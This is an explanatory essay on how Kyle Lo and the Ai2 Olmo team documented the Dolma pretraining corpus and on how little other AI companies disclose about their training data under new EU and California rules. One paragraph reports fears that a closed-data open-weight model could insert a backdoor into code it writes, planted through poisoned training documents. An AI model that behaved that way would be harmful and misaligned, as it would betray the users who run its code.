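# Kyle Lo on documenting and disclosing the training data of language models

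## Kyle Lo's work and the basics of documenting training data

Kyle Lo is a language model researcher. He and Luca Soldaini led the work on training data for Olmo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text called its pretraining corpus. Most companies that build language models disclose little about this text. Lo and his colleagues published their corpus, Dolma, along with an account of how they made it.

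Lo holds a master's degree in statistics from the University of Washington. According to *Kyle Lo*, an older biography from NISO, a standards body for libraries and publishers, he worked on Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for academic papers. By February 2026 he was co-leading the Olmo project, according to the biography for his talk *Olmo 3* (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin. In about mid-May 2026, GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* named him and Soldaini among at least ten former Ai2 people who had gone to Microsoft. Microsoft confirmed the hires, and Ai2 confirmed the departures. A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the researchers work on the team's core mission and on post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Lo has made no known public statement about data disclosure since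 the move, so it is unclear whether his views have changed.

Lo was building datasets well before Dolma. S2ORC (2020), the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, gave researchers a large collection of machine-readable academic papers. He also co-created CORD-19, a similar collection of coronavirus research. He then contributed to ROOTS, a multilingual corpus of about 400 billion tokens that BigScience, an international research collaboration, assembled to train its model BLOOM. Lo was one of many authors, so ROOTS is weak evidence of what he himself wanted. In 2023 he and Soldaini made peS2o, a plain-text version of the Semantic Scholar papers for pretraining, which became the academic part of Dolma.

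### The evidence for his views

Lo wrote very little of this evidence alone. The main text is *Dolma* (2024), by Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, which has thirty-six authors. Lo is listed last, a position that usually goes to a senior author in this field, and he and Soldaini are the two contacts. He helped lead the paper, so it is fair to hold him to its claims. That is less fair with a paper like the Olmo 3 technical report, where he is one of more than sixty authors and a given sentence may be entirely someone else's.

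His talks, posts and interviews are closer to his own voice, but they have problems too. He posts on X and Bluesky, and anyone quoting a post from a mirror site should check it against the original first. In the longest interview, Nathan Lambert, then a colleague at Ai2, spoke with Lo, Soldaini and the engineer Dirk Groeneveld about Olmo 2 for his newsletter and podcast, Interconnects. An AI system produced the transcript, and Lambert warns above it that the attribution of lines to speakers "was poor."

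The warning is easy to confirm. Lambert writes in his notes that Lo mistakenly called *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* a "Hitchhiker's" guide, but the transcript puts that slip under Lambert's name. Lo and Soldaini both worked on data and often finish each other's thoughts, so a line about data under Lo's name could well be Soldaini's. The interview is good evidence of the data team's views, but less reliable for attributing them to individual members.

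### How a pretraining corpus is made

Most training text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion pages collected since 2007. The raw pages are in many languages and are full of menus, cookie notices, spam and half-sentences, so turning them into a corpus mostly means removing text.

Soldaini and colleagues describe each filter as a combination of a unit of text, a way of scoring it, and a rule for text that fails. A language filter, for example, might use a small classifier to estimate how likely it is that a whole page is in English, and drop any page that scores below 0.5. For Dolma, that rule removed 61.7 percent of the web data by size. Other filters detect toxic sentences, personal information or text that does not read like prose, and may cut a sentence or a paragraph while keeping the rest of the page.

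Dolma's toolkit finds duplicate text with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that works like a long row of switches, all initially off. For each paragraph, the program computes several positions in the row and turns on those switches. If all the switches for a later paragraph are already on, the program treats that paragraph as a repeat. This method sometimes mistakes a new paragraph for an old one, but it catches every exact repeat without comparing paragraphs one by one. For decontamination, the team first loads the test questions into the filter. Any training text then flagged as a repeat is probably a leaked test question.

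The remaining text is combined into a mixture. Each source's share is its token count multiplied by the number of times the model will train on it, divided by the total of these products across all sources. Encyclopedic text makes up about 4.3 billion of Dolma's roughly 3 trillion tokens, or 0.14 percent. Training on it twice would roughly double its share, to 0.28 percent, without any new text being collected.

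In the Interconnects transcript, Lo says that safety filters, quality filters and deduplication all interact, to the point where even the order of operations gives an endless space to search. For example, if a filter strips the last line from a million pages, pages that differed may become identical, and deduplication will then remove pages it would otherwise have kept.

None of this can be learned by inspecting the finished model. A model is a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts them a little with every batch of text, so no document is stored in a particular place. A tester can sometimes get a model to recite a passage, which is good evidence that the passage was in the corpus, but a failed attempt says little about whether it was. Text that a filter removed leaves no trace in the model. If a model is bad at Scottish law, an outsider can't tell whether the builders never collected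 any text on it, a filter removed the pages as boilerplate, the share was tiny, or the model is too small.

Lo recalls in the transcript that when his team started on Olmo in 2023, there "definitely wasn't any" open pretraining dataset, so they used the papers on Gopher (a DeepMind model) and Llama 1 (Meta's) to try to reconstruct what those builders had done. Taken literally, his recollection is wrong. Soldaini and colleagues themselves list C4 (175 billion tokens) and the Pile (387 billion) as open corpora that already existed. They complained about the size of these corpora, so Lo presumably meant that no open dataset was large enough.

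RedPajama v1, a corpus of about 1.2 trillion tokens, was another group's attempt to reconstruct Llama 1's training data from Meta's published description. The description was good enough to produce a usable corpus, but later researchers found enough quality problems to recommend substantial further cleaning before any large training run. Near the end of the interview, Lo is still complaining, if the line is his, that "we spend so much time guess working" from other people's incomplete accounts.

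### Datasheets and provenance

The standard tool for writing such things down is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). They took the idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet giving its operating limits and test results. Their version is a list of questions for a dataset's makers, running from why they made it to who will maintain it. Among other things, it asks:

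- For what purpose did you create the dataset, and who paid for it?
- Is it a sample from some larger set, and if so, how did you draw the sample?
- How did you acquire the data, and over what period?
- Did you keep the raw data as well as the cleaned version?

The datasheet's questions about raw data and purpose matter for a pretraining corpus. The answer to the first determines whether anyone can later undo a bad filter, and the answer to the second shows users what the corpus is unsuited to. Soldaini and colleagues cite the datasheet's motivation questions when they explain their design goals, one of which was to limit Dolma to English.

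A datasheet can be filled in honestly and still tell the reader little. An answer such as "We removed low-quality text" doesn't explain how quality was judged. In a footnote, Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" because such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological." One common score, for instance, measures how much a page resembles Wikipedia. Readers need to see the rule itself, and the Dolma team put the details of their filtering rules in the datasheet for this reason or a similar one.

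Provenance records where each part of a corpus came from, when, and on what terms, which a description of the whole corpus cannot do. For example, a novel from Project Gutenberg, which distributes public-domain books, can have the same text as a copy from a pirate collection. Only the record of origin distinguishes them, and that may be all a lawyer, a publisher or a careful developer cares about. Academic papers usually come with authors, dates and a publisher attached, but most web pages don't. Soldaini remarks in the Interconnects interview that much web data has no useful metadata beyond the page's address, and that even the address takes work to make useful.

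Researchers who grade disclosure now treat these as separate matters. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of pretraining disclosure across successive model releases, has one criterion each for the size, languages and subject areas of the data. The language criterion requires developers to list every language above 1 percent, with its share and the method of labelling. For subject areas, "internet data" is too vague to earn the point. A company could do well on these three and still completely fail the criterion for acquisition, which is whether an outsider could rebuild the data from what the developer has disclosed.

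### What counts as open

Soldaini and colleagues call openness a core tenet of their work and define it as both sharing the data and documenting how they curated it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, requires less in its definition of open-source AI. Developers must describe their training data in detail and list where others can obtain any data that is available, but they need not publish the data.

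Outside researchers need both the training data and its documentation. With documentation alone, they are in the same position as the RedPajama team, who had a recipe but no way to compare their result with the original. Releasing a model without documentation also causes problems. In the interview, Lo describes a July 2024 version of the first Olmo model that was released with its weights and checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) but no blog post and little documentation. It turned out to be one of the harder models to do research with, and the team steered people back to the April version. "You want to be fully open, but you don't want to add noise," he says, adding that a half-baked release wastes the time of whoever picks it up.

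Openness also changes what goes into the corpus, because a lab may be willing to train on text that it would not release for download. The Dolma team wanted to match the recipes behind existing models as closely as they could, so that findings on Dolma would apply to those models too. But they left out Books3, a collection of books used to train Llama 1, because it was at the center of copyright lawsuits. They also filtered out personal information, a step hardly mentioned in earlier recipes. Where the two aims conflicted, the team chose openness and accepted a less faithful copy. Openness also slowed the work. When Lambert asks whether a lab that kept its data private could make faster progress, the answer attributed to Lo is "Oh, my God. Such a time sink."

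The definition separates two kinds of model that people often call "open source." With an open-weight model, such as Llama 2 or Mistral's early models, anyone can download the parameters and run them, but the training data may remain secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation. Lo compares Olmo 3 with "weights-only" models in the abstract for his 2026 talk, and argues that sharing data, code and checkpoints allows research that final weights do not. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (November 2025) calls the whole package the "model flow." Ai2 has continued to release fully open models since Lo left. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) announced five small ones at the end of November.

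Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a weblog about language models, gives a practical reason why the distinction matters even to people who only want to run a model. Some companies refuse to use Chinese open-weight models even on their own machines, where nothing can leak back to the makers. Willison attributes this to the closed training data, because nobody can conclusively rule out that such a model would insert a backdoor into the code it writes. Publishing the data would give investigators something to examine, but it would not settle the matter, because a few poisoned documents are hard to spot among billions.

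Soldaini and colleagues give two reasons for transparency, the first of which concerns users. Models do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data and can pick up social biases from it, so a developer who knows what is in the corpus can better guess where a model will fail. Someone building a tool for nurses, for example, would like to know whether the model was trained on clinical notes or mostly on wellness blogs. This reason doesn't strictly require releasing the corpus, since a good enough description would do for most users if they could trust it.

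The second reason is scientific, and it does need the data. Researchers studying how a corpus shapes a model's behavior, such as what the model memorizes or whether leaked test questions inflate its scores, have to be able to search the text, change it and train again. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (August 2026) reports that the team traced Olmo's social reasoning back through its training data and found that writing rich in dialogue and personal relationships had an outsized influence. Ai2 has an interest in publicizing such a result, but it is hard to see how anyone could have attempted the study on a model with secret data.

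The Olmo team has also relied on other people's openness. In the Interconnects interview, Groeneveld describes a training run for a 70-billion-parameter model that kept breaking down. To find the cause, his group compared it with Amber, a model from the LLM360 project that had trained without the same trouble and whose makers had released its data and setup. They tried changes, mostly one at a time, until training was stable.

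It is harder to say how far findings on an open model carry over to closed ones. The Dolma team followed known recipes partly so that outsiders could use their corpus to study models "developed behind closed doors." The corpus is useful for this to the extent that it resembles the closed ones, which only the companies that hold them can check.

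## How Dolma and later Olmo data were documented

The Dolma paper is the fullest account of how Lo's team documented its data, and it includes a list of who did what. According to that list, the two project leads, Lo and Soldaini, talked with lawyers about which sources to use. Lo also helped design the processing toolkit, build the filter for personal information and evaluate the filter for toxic text. Others led the work on licensing, with feedback from Lo. Everyone helped document their own parts, so Lo probably contributed to the passages on sources and personal information, but those passages are unsigned.

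Besides matching known recipes and staying open, the team wanted 2 to 3 trillion tokens, enough to study how model size and data size interact. Where earlier recipes gave no clear answer, they planned to choose whatever made models score better, but this turned out to conflict with the token target.

### Where the text came from

Dolma's 3.06 trillion tokens come from six kinds of sources. Web pages supply about 2.5 trillion, and the rest come from GitHub code (411 billion), Reddit posts (89 billion), academic papers (70 billion), public-domain books (6 billion) and encyclopedic text (4.3 billion).

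The datasheet, an appendix to the paper, dates each download. The team fetched Common Crawl between March 17 and 27, 2023, Project Gutenberg on April 3, the code on May 28 and the academic papers on June 30. Most documents also have an identifier from their source, such as a web address, a code repository's name or a paper's Semantic Scholar number. Someone who finds a strange page in Dolma can look up its address in Common Crawl's archive and recover the original.

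Continued access to the Reddit data was already doubtful when the team wrote in the datasheet that every source is a snapshot that "should remain fixed and available." The team used 422 monthly files from Pushshift, a project that collected Reddit posts. Pushshift stopped distributing them when Reddit changed the terms for its data, and the same answer in the datasheet refers readers to torrents and web archives instead.

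The datasheet also lists the terms for each source. These are informative for Wikipedia, which has a Creative Commons license, and for the code, which came from a collection of permissively licensed repositories. For Common Crawl, the datasheet gives only the archive's own terms of use, which don't provide permission from the people who wrote the pages. So for most of the corpus, a reader can find out where a document came from but not whether its author allowed anyone to reuse it. Leaving out Books3, a notorious collection, did little about copyrighted text in the other sources. Soldaini and colleagues concede that no available tool could reliably detect such text in a corpus this large.

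### How the team cut down the web text

The web text started at 175.1 terabytes. The team first ran it through CCNet, a set of tools that other groups had used for Llama 1 and RedPajama. CCNet dropped pages that weren't in English and paragraphs that recurred across many pages, mostly headers and menus, which left 27.7 terabytes. The team then removed 53.2 percent of the remaining documents because their web addresses were repeats, and 14.9 percent of the rest because their text was empty or identical to another page's.

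The team then applied quality rules. One set, taken from Gopher, flagged 15.23 percent of the characters. Its rules include rejecting a page if it has fewer than 50 words, if more than 90 percent of its lines start with a bullet point, or if it contains fewer than two of eight common words such as "the" and "with." A rule about end punctuation, adapted from C4, flagged 22.73 percent. Next, the team applied the filters for toxic text and personal information. It deleted repeated paragraphs, such as the same byline under every article by one author, last because cutting paragraphs earlier could have disrupted the analysis of whole pages.

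Readers can't multiply these percentages to calculate how much the data shrank, because some are percentages of documents and others are percentages of characters. Still, the rules are specific enough for another team to apply.

They also make it easier to see why the authors call such filters ideological. The rules favor text that looks like edited prose. They don't measure how informative or complete it is, although the word "quality" suggests they do. Song lyrics or a chat between friends who don't use periods would do badly, however interesting they were. The team also dropped Reddit comments with fewer than three votes, which comes close to treating popularity as quality.

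CCNet scores each page by its resemblance to Wikipedia, and people often read the resulting groups as high, medium and low quality. The team unexpectedly found that its own rules barely changed the proportions of the three groups. This supports the objection, because two methods both called "quality filters" were apparently measuring different things.

The team also checked whether its filters were biased against some kinds of English. The language filter correctly accepted every document in a collection of texts from nine countries. The toxicity filter flagged comments from different countries' Reddit forums at rates within five percentage points of each other. These similar rates are reassuring only if the forums were about equally toxic, which the team assumed.

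### Choosing filters by experiment

The Dolma team chose between rules by running data ablations. In a data ablation, researchers train one small model on data with a particular change and another on data without it, keep everything else the same, and compare their scores. The team used models with 1.2 billion parameters, stopped training at 150 billion tokens, and tested them on eight sets of questions, mostly about common sense and elementary science. For example, the punctuation rule alone beat both the full C4 rules and the full Gopher rules, but combining it with the Gopher rules did best, so the team used that combination.

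For the toxicity filter, the team trained two small classifiers on forum comments that people had labeled as toxic or harmless, one to detect hate and one to detect obscene content. Each classifier gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1, and the filter deletes sentences that score above a chosen threshold. The team tried a threshold of 0.0004, which deleted 29.1 to 34.9 percent of the text, and one of 0.4, which deleted 5.5 to 7.3 percent.

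The models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better, so the team should have chosen the stricter threshold under their own principle of following the evidence. They chose the looser one because the stricter one would have left them short of their token target.

This was partly a planning error. The team had downloaded only 25 of Common Crawl's snapshots (97 existed by February 2024), assuming that cleaning would shrink the text at least tenfold. But the filters overlapped much less than expected. Three filters that each remove 20 percent of the text they are given leave 80 percent of a corpus if they all target the same text, but only about 51 percent if each removes 20 percent of what the previous one left. The authors call the small overlap surprising and write that future versions will start with more web text and use stricter thresholds.

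This is good documentation because a vaguer account would have hidden a choice that affected roughly a quarter of the web text and made the models somewhat worse. It also lets anyone who prefers the stricter threshold run the filter again on the published corpus, since a stricter setting only removes more text. Loosening the filter is harder because the deleted sentences are gone.

The experiments are weaker evidence than they appear. Soldaini and colleagues warn that choices made with models this small may not suit larger ones. Ai2 researchers have since studied when tests on small models are reliable. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, compares the gaps between different models' benchmark scores with how much one model's score fluctuates late in training. Where the fluctuation is large relative to the gaps, small models are a poor guide to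 large ones. Some of Dolma's choices may therefore rest on noise, though the toxicity result is less likely to, because it came from a very large change in the data.

### Where the documentation disagrees with itself

The main text and the datasheet describe the same corpus, so their details should match. Often they don't:

| Detail | Main text | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots | 25 | 24 |
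| Toxic text removed at the 0.4 threshold | 5.5–7.3% | 1.01% |
| Personal information on web pages: masked | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Personal information on web pages: whole page removed | 0.001% | 0.11% |
| What the punctuation rule removes | Paragraphs without end punctuation | Pages where over half the lines lack it |
| First Reddit posts | December 2005 | June 2005 |
| Minimum length of a Reddit submission | 400 characters | 500 characters |
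| Unit for removing Reddit duplicates | Whole posts | Paragraphs |
| Reddit posts with personal information | Deleted | Masked |

Some of these hardly matter. Both parts of the paper give the same range of snapshots, so the difference between 24 and 25 is probably a counting error. The datasheet also has the labels swapped on its search patterns for phone numbers and IP addresses, which a programmer would notice at once.

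The figures for personal information are more troubling, because the two removal rates differ by a factor of 110. The main text counts documents. The datasheet doesn't name a unit here, but it counts characters for several other filters. If it also counts characters here, both figures could be right only if the removed pages were around a hundred times longer than average. That is possible for huge contact directories, but it seems unlikely.

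The punctuation rule matters most to anyone rebuilding the corpus. If a page has six lines of menu text and four lines of good prose, one version of the rule keeps the prose and the other removes the whole page.

In the datasheet, the team answers a question about errors, noise or redundancies in the data with "Not that we are aware of," apart from a little web text that network failures may have lost. The mismatches in the documentation don't make this answer false, because the question is about the data. But a finding in another appendix makes it false, or nearly so: six sets of test questions, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, appear in Dolma in full. Many of the leaked tests came from copies on GitHub. The team kept them out of its own evaluations, but a user who read only the datasheet could easily test a model on questions from its training data.

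These discrepancies probably arose because several people wrote up a changing project and nobody reconciled the drafts. They don't look like concealment. Outsiders can settle most of them by checking the public data and code. For example, finding one 450-character Reddit submission in the corpus would show that the 500-character minimum was wrong.

Ai2 didn't make Dolma's raw data available for download. It kept the originals for every source except Common Crawl, for which it saved only the plain text that had passed the English filter. The datasheet invites anyone who needs the raw data to contact the authors.

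### Consent and the license

The team did not ask people for permission to use their writing. They explain in the datasheet that they followed the practice of similar projects in not contacting the people who wrote the Reddit posts or web pages. An ethics committee with members from inside and outside Ai2 reviewed the plans. People can fill in a form to have their text removed, but they first have to learn that it is in the corpus, and Ai2 can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

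Lo had already co-authored a proposal for a different approach, data stewardship, with Yacine Jernite and colleagues in 2022. Soldaini and colleagues describe it in the Dolma paper as a framework for collecting and reflecting the explicit interests of data owners. They mention it alongside data trusts and licensing deals, which could also secure explicit consent.

They decline to adopt any of these frameworks for Dolma. They argue that no leading model was trained on data gathered this way, so a corpus built on consent would poorly represent the data behind existing models. They say they will consider the frameworks for future versions as others adopt them.

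This is a reasonable account of Dolma's purpose, since researchers who want to know how scraped text shapes a model need scraped text. As a general position it is circular, because if every lab waits for the others to act first, none will. The team did depart from existing recipes for other reasons, such as the lawsuits over Books3, but requiring consent would have removed most of the web rather than one collection. Both papers have many authors, so it would be rash to say that Lo changed his mind between them.

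Dolma's license also changed. In February 2024, Willison (2024) noted in *Open Language Models (OLMos) and the LLM landscape* that Dolma was under Ai2's own "ImpACT" license. The final version of Soldaini and colleagues' paper gives the license as ODC-By, a standard license that lets people use, share and adapt a dataset if they credit its makers. C4 and S2ORC already used ODC-By, and a familiar license makes a corpus easier to adopt.

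In the datasheet, the team still describes a license that forbids discriminatory uses and writes that Ai2 restricts access to the data. These terms fit ImpACT much better than ODC-By, so the answers probably predate the switch. This matters more than a wrong snapshot count, because the team cites these restrictions, which no longer apply under ODC-By, when it explains how it protects people from harm. Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, is also released under ODC-By. Ai2's *Dolma3 Pool*, the page that accompanies the data, describes the corpus as intended for research and education and links to guidelines on responsible use.

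### From one corpus to a series of datasets

The published datasheet describes version 1.6 of Dolma. According to VentureBeat, the first Olmo model used version 1.5, and Ai2 then moved to version 1.7, which added sources such as Stack Exchange and a collection of mathematical web pages. The paper mentions version 1.7 only as a later release that improved results. The most detailed documentation therefore covers a slightly different corpus from those used to train the main models.

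In the Interconnects interview, Lo comes closest to giving advice on documentation when he complains that the July 2024 release of Olmo was poorly documented. He says the team now recommends Olmo 2 "because it has all the documentation." Soldaini says documentation is slow because the person who ran an experiment has to write down what they know. Without that, he says, Ai2 could open up its storage and the files would be "utterly useless." Groeneveld would also like to publish the failed runs, but describing them takes time, and something else always seems more urgent.

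By Olmo 2, the team had more to describe because it was training in stages, with a short "midtraining" phase near the end that used different data from the main run. For Olmo 3, in November 2025, Ai2 published separate datasets for different stages. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, links to a main mixture of 5.5 trillion tokens, two later mixtures of 100 billion tokens each, and data for post-training. Its reviewers found the post-training data well organized and the code well described.

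InfoQ (2025) gives the size of Dolma 3 as 9.3 trillion tokens, while VentureBeat gives it as six trillion. The larger figure is probably the full pool of cleaned text, and the smaller one the mixture that Ai2 drew from it for training. Heineman reports that filtering and deduplication reduced the web portion from 255 billion documents to 39 billion and then to 10 billion.

The way the mixture of sources is chosen has changed as well. The Dolma team left the mixture up to users. They tried four mixtures and found, for instance, that raising the share of academic papers and other reference text from 4.9 to 24.2 percent made almost no difference to how well a model predicted academic papers. For Olmo 3, as Heineman describes it, the team trained many tiny models on random mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts a model's scores from its mixture, and solved for the best one. A datasheet can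 record the resulting shares, but explaining why the data contains a given amount of code now requires describing the whole experiment. Lo makes a similar point in the interview, saying that after the first version or so of a dataset, "the human intuition piece is just gone."

It is unclear whether Ai2 has written a datasheet like Dolma's for the Olmo 2 or Olmo 3 data. But Heineman, a former colleague of Lo's, still lists "documentation and analysis" among the things that a fully open model must include.

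Ai2 has sometimes overstated what publishing its training data achieves. When Olmo 3 came out, VentureBeat reported that Ai2's Noah Smith had claimed that, because the data is public, companies can trust that the model wasn't trained on anything it shouldn't have been. Publishing the data only lets companies check this, and the Dolma paper, which Smith co-wrote, acknowledges that large web crawls may contain copyrighted text.

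Ai2 announced another model, Olmo Hybrid, in March 2026, about two months before news of Lo's move to Microsoft. The Olmicro models came out after he had left and range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Wiggers, the release included the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and evaluation results. Ai2 made the models for researchers with modest computing power, who could change the data, retrain one of the smaller models and check whether the published account is complete.

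## What AI companies disclose about their data, and why they disclose less

Few other developers publish enough to allow that kind of check. In an appendix to the Dolma paper, Soldaini and colleagues reviewed the papers on six well-known language models to see which of eight things the developers had disclosed: the size of the corpus, where the text came from, and how they handled personal information, toxicity, language, quality, deduplication and decontamination.

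The six models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are out of date, but the eight questions are still useful. The paper's list of contributions credits Li Lucy with an extensive review of earlier models and corpora, so she may have done much of the reading behind the appendix.

### The six models

The entry for Anthropic's Claude is a single sentence, in which the team writes that "we know next to nothing" about its pretraining data.

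OpenAI disclosed a little about GPT-4's training data. The text came from the internet and outside suppliers, mostly dated from before September 2021, and was mostly in English. OpenAI removed documents that broke its usage policies, such as erotic content. It didn't give the corpus size or discuss removing test questions, but it measured how many had leaked into the data and reported some leakage from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

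Google listed the kinds of text used to train PaLM 2 (web pages, books, code, mathematics and conversations) and gave the shares of the most common languages. It also reported filtering for quality, personal information and duplicates, but gave no details, such as what the filters removed.

Meta's OPT, from 2022, came with a datasheet and is much better documented. Meta named the datasets, gave the total as 180 billion tokens and explained some awkward decisions. For example, it dropped parts of the Pile because they had destabilized a small model in training, and it kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which shrank that source by 66 percent. But Meta didn't discuss personal information, toxicity, quality filtering or decontamination.

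Soldaini and colleagues write that data practices have grown "increasingly closed." Their best evidence comes from Meta's next two models, both released in 2023:

| Question | Llama 1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.4 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
| Provenance | Named sources, with the share of each | No named sources; no Meta user data |
| Personal information | Nothing reported | Left out some sites with a lot of it, without naming them |
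| Toxicity | Nothing reported | Apparently no filter, but measured afterward |
| Language | Method and threshold for web pages | Measured afterward |
| Quality | Resemblance to Wikipedia, without the threshold | Nothing reported |
| Deduplication | Methods for web pages, code and books | Nothing reported |
| Decontamination | Nothing reported | Method described at length |

For Llama 1, Meta published the whole mixture: 67 percent Common Crawl, 15 percent C4, 4.5 percent each of GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5 percent arXiv papers and 2 percent Stack Exchange. It also said that the model had trained on Wikipedia and the books twice. For Llama 2, it disclosed only that it had given some sources extra weight.

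Meta gave some answer to six of the questions for Llama 2, compared with five for Llama 1, but it stopped naming the sources of its data, which was the information outsiders needed most. The RedPajama team could rebuild Llama 1's data because Meta had named the sources, and nobody could have done the same for Llama 2.

Lo's team relied on that kind of disclosure when it used the Gopher and Llama 1 papers as guides. The Gopher paper "had most documentation," according to a line attributed to Lo in the Interconnects transcript. If the team had started a year later with only the newest papers, it would have had much less to copy.

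The appendix is weak evidence about the industry. It covers six models, and Meta is the only company with more than one. Soldaini and colleagues didn't score the answers, so there is no agreed way to weigh a full list of sources against a good account of decontamination. They were also building an open alternative, and they introduce the appendix to illustrate why clear documentation is needed. They often write "N/A" where a developer reported nothing, so Meta may well have filtered personal information out of Llama 1's data without mentioning it.

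### Disclosure since 2023

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger and more systematic record. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern how the companies acquired and processed their data and what it contains. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Training data was among the most opaque topics.

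The drop exaggerates how much companies changed. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team rewrote the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to meet. Also, only 30 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before, and much of the 2024 improvement had come from information that companies first published in their reports that year. It seems safer to conclude that most companies have disclosed little about their data throughout.

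The evidence of a real decline is again strongest for Meta. Of the six companies the team scored in all three years, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025, and its score fell by about half in the final year alone. On decontamination, Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Companies that release a model's weights aren't necessarily open about its data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30 points. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of the data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The sixteen evidently leave out some of the most open projects, because Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss consortium in the same report for releasing its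 model's data and training code.

IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, so a large company can disclose far more than its rivals do. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, as IBM does, scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions before they buy.

### What the new laws require

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 that year with only very brief descriptions of their training data. More than six months after the template came out, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) still found no summary from any major developer.

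Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and more summaries then appeared. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gives the count that week. The lab has since found 80 summaries and believes that 46 are missing. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Small open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative got mostly A grades. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Olmo is not on any of the lab's lists.

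In August, the lab found that most companies named Common Crawl as a source but not which version they had used, so nobody could look up which pages were in it. The template has a field for the websites a company crawled, but no company had named any. Some companies, including Mistral, didn't identify their crawlers, and website owners need that information to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them.

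The researchers who assigned the grades also see significant shortcomings in the template. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article for Tech Policy Press, they write that it is still the best chance, for now, of glimpsing the data behind the leading models.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to give a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories, including copyrighted material, how they acquired the data, and any cleaning or filtering. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes the early responses as broad and vague at best. OpenAI, for instance, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data (text or other material generated by AI), and data from human labelers and users, which would describe almost any large model.

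Orr also doubts that longer lists would help much. A company can disclose that it crawled the web without explaining how its crawler chose pages, and he cites research showing that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language institutions. He adds that documentation written after the fact tends to make a messy series of decisions look orderly. The Dolma team avoided this at least once, when it admitted to choosing a weaker toxicity filter because it was running short of tokens. A high-level summary has little room for such detail.

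### One disclosure from 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists research among the reasons for releasing the weights. The company has also published two documents about its data. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) is its completed EU template. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* is a short statement about its models in general. It doesn't mention California's law, but its headings closely resemble the law's categories. Together, the two documents give these answers to the Dolma team's eight questions:

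- **Size:** More than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top box on the EU form. Willison gives a more useful figure in his post on the release: 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.
- **Provenance:** Common Crawl is the only dataset named. The company also ran its own crawlers in 2025 and 2026, licensed some text and images, and obtained other private data, but it names no crawler or supplier.
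- **Personal information:** The data "may contain" it. There is nothing about removing it.
- **Toxicity:** Nothing, apart from "some filtering to remove illegal data."
- **Language:** Multilingual, "with languages including English."
- **Quality:** Processing "may include" filtering out junk.
- **Deduplication:** Processing "may include" this too.
- **Decontamination:** Nothing.

In the field for the most relevant websites crawled, the company wrote that these included "resources and repositories" with academic, scientific, mathematical, code-related and general content, but it didn't name any. It gave July 2026, the month of release, as the latest date of data collection. That would be very late for pretraining text, so the date presumably refers to a later stage of training.

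Three years earlier, Meta voluntarily disclosed much more about where Llama 1's text came from. The Inkling documents cover some things the Dolma team didn't ask about, such as synthetic data and whether the company trained on its users' conversations (it says it didn't). But Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the general statement, which seems fair.

Inkling's EU summary nevertheless got a C+ for both transparency and usefulness, a better pair of grades than any Claude or GPT summary. The section scores in AI Accountability Lab's *Inkling* (2026) help explain these grades. The section on crawled data got only 40 percent for usefulness, but the one on data processing got full marks for transparency, although the company wrote little there beyond promising to respect access controls and filter out some illegal material. The lab grades how well a company has filled in the form.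 Because the form has no dedicated fields for quality filtering, deduplication or decontamination, a company could get an A and still leave half of the Dolma team's questions unanswered.

Companies can disclose more than this without releasing their data. In June 2026, Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1 and advertised its training data as "clean and commercially licensed." Willison at first hoped that Microsoft had avoided training on an unlicensed copy of the web, but he corrected his post after reading the technical paper, which describes the data in some detail from page 80 onward. Microsoft had crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages, filtered out adult and piracy-related sites, among others, to leave 794 billion, and added 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl.

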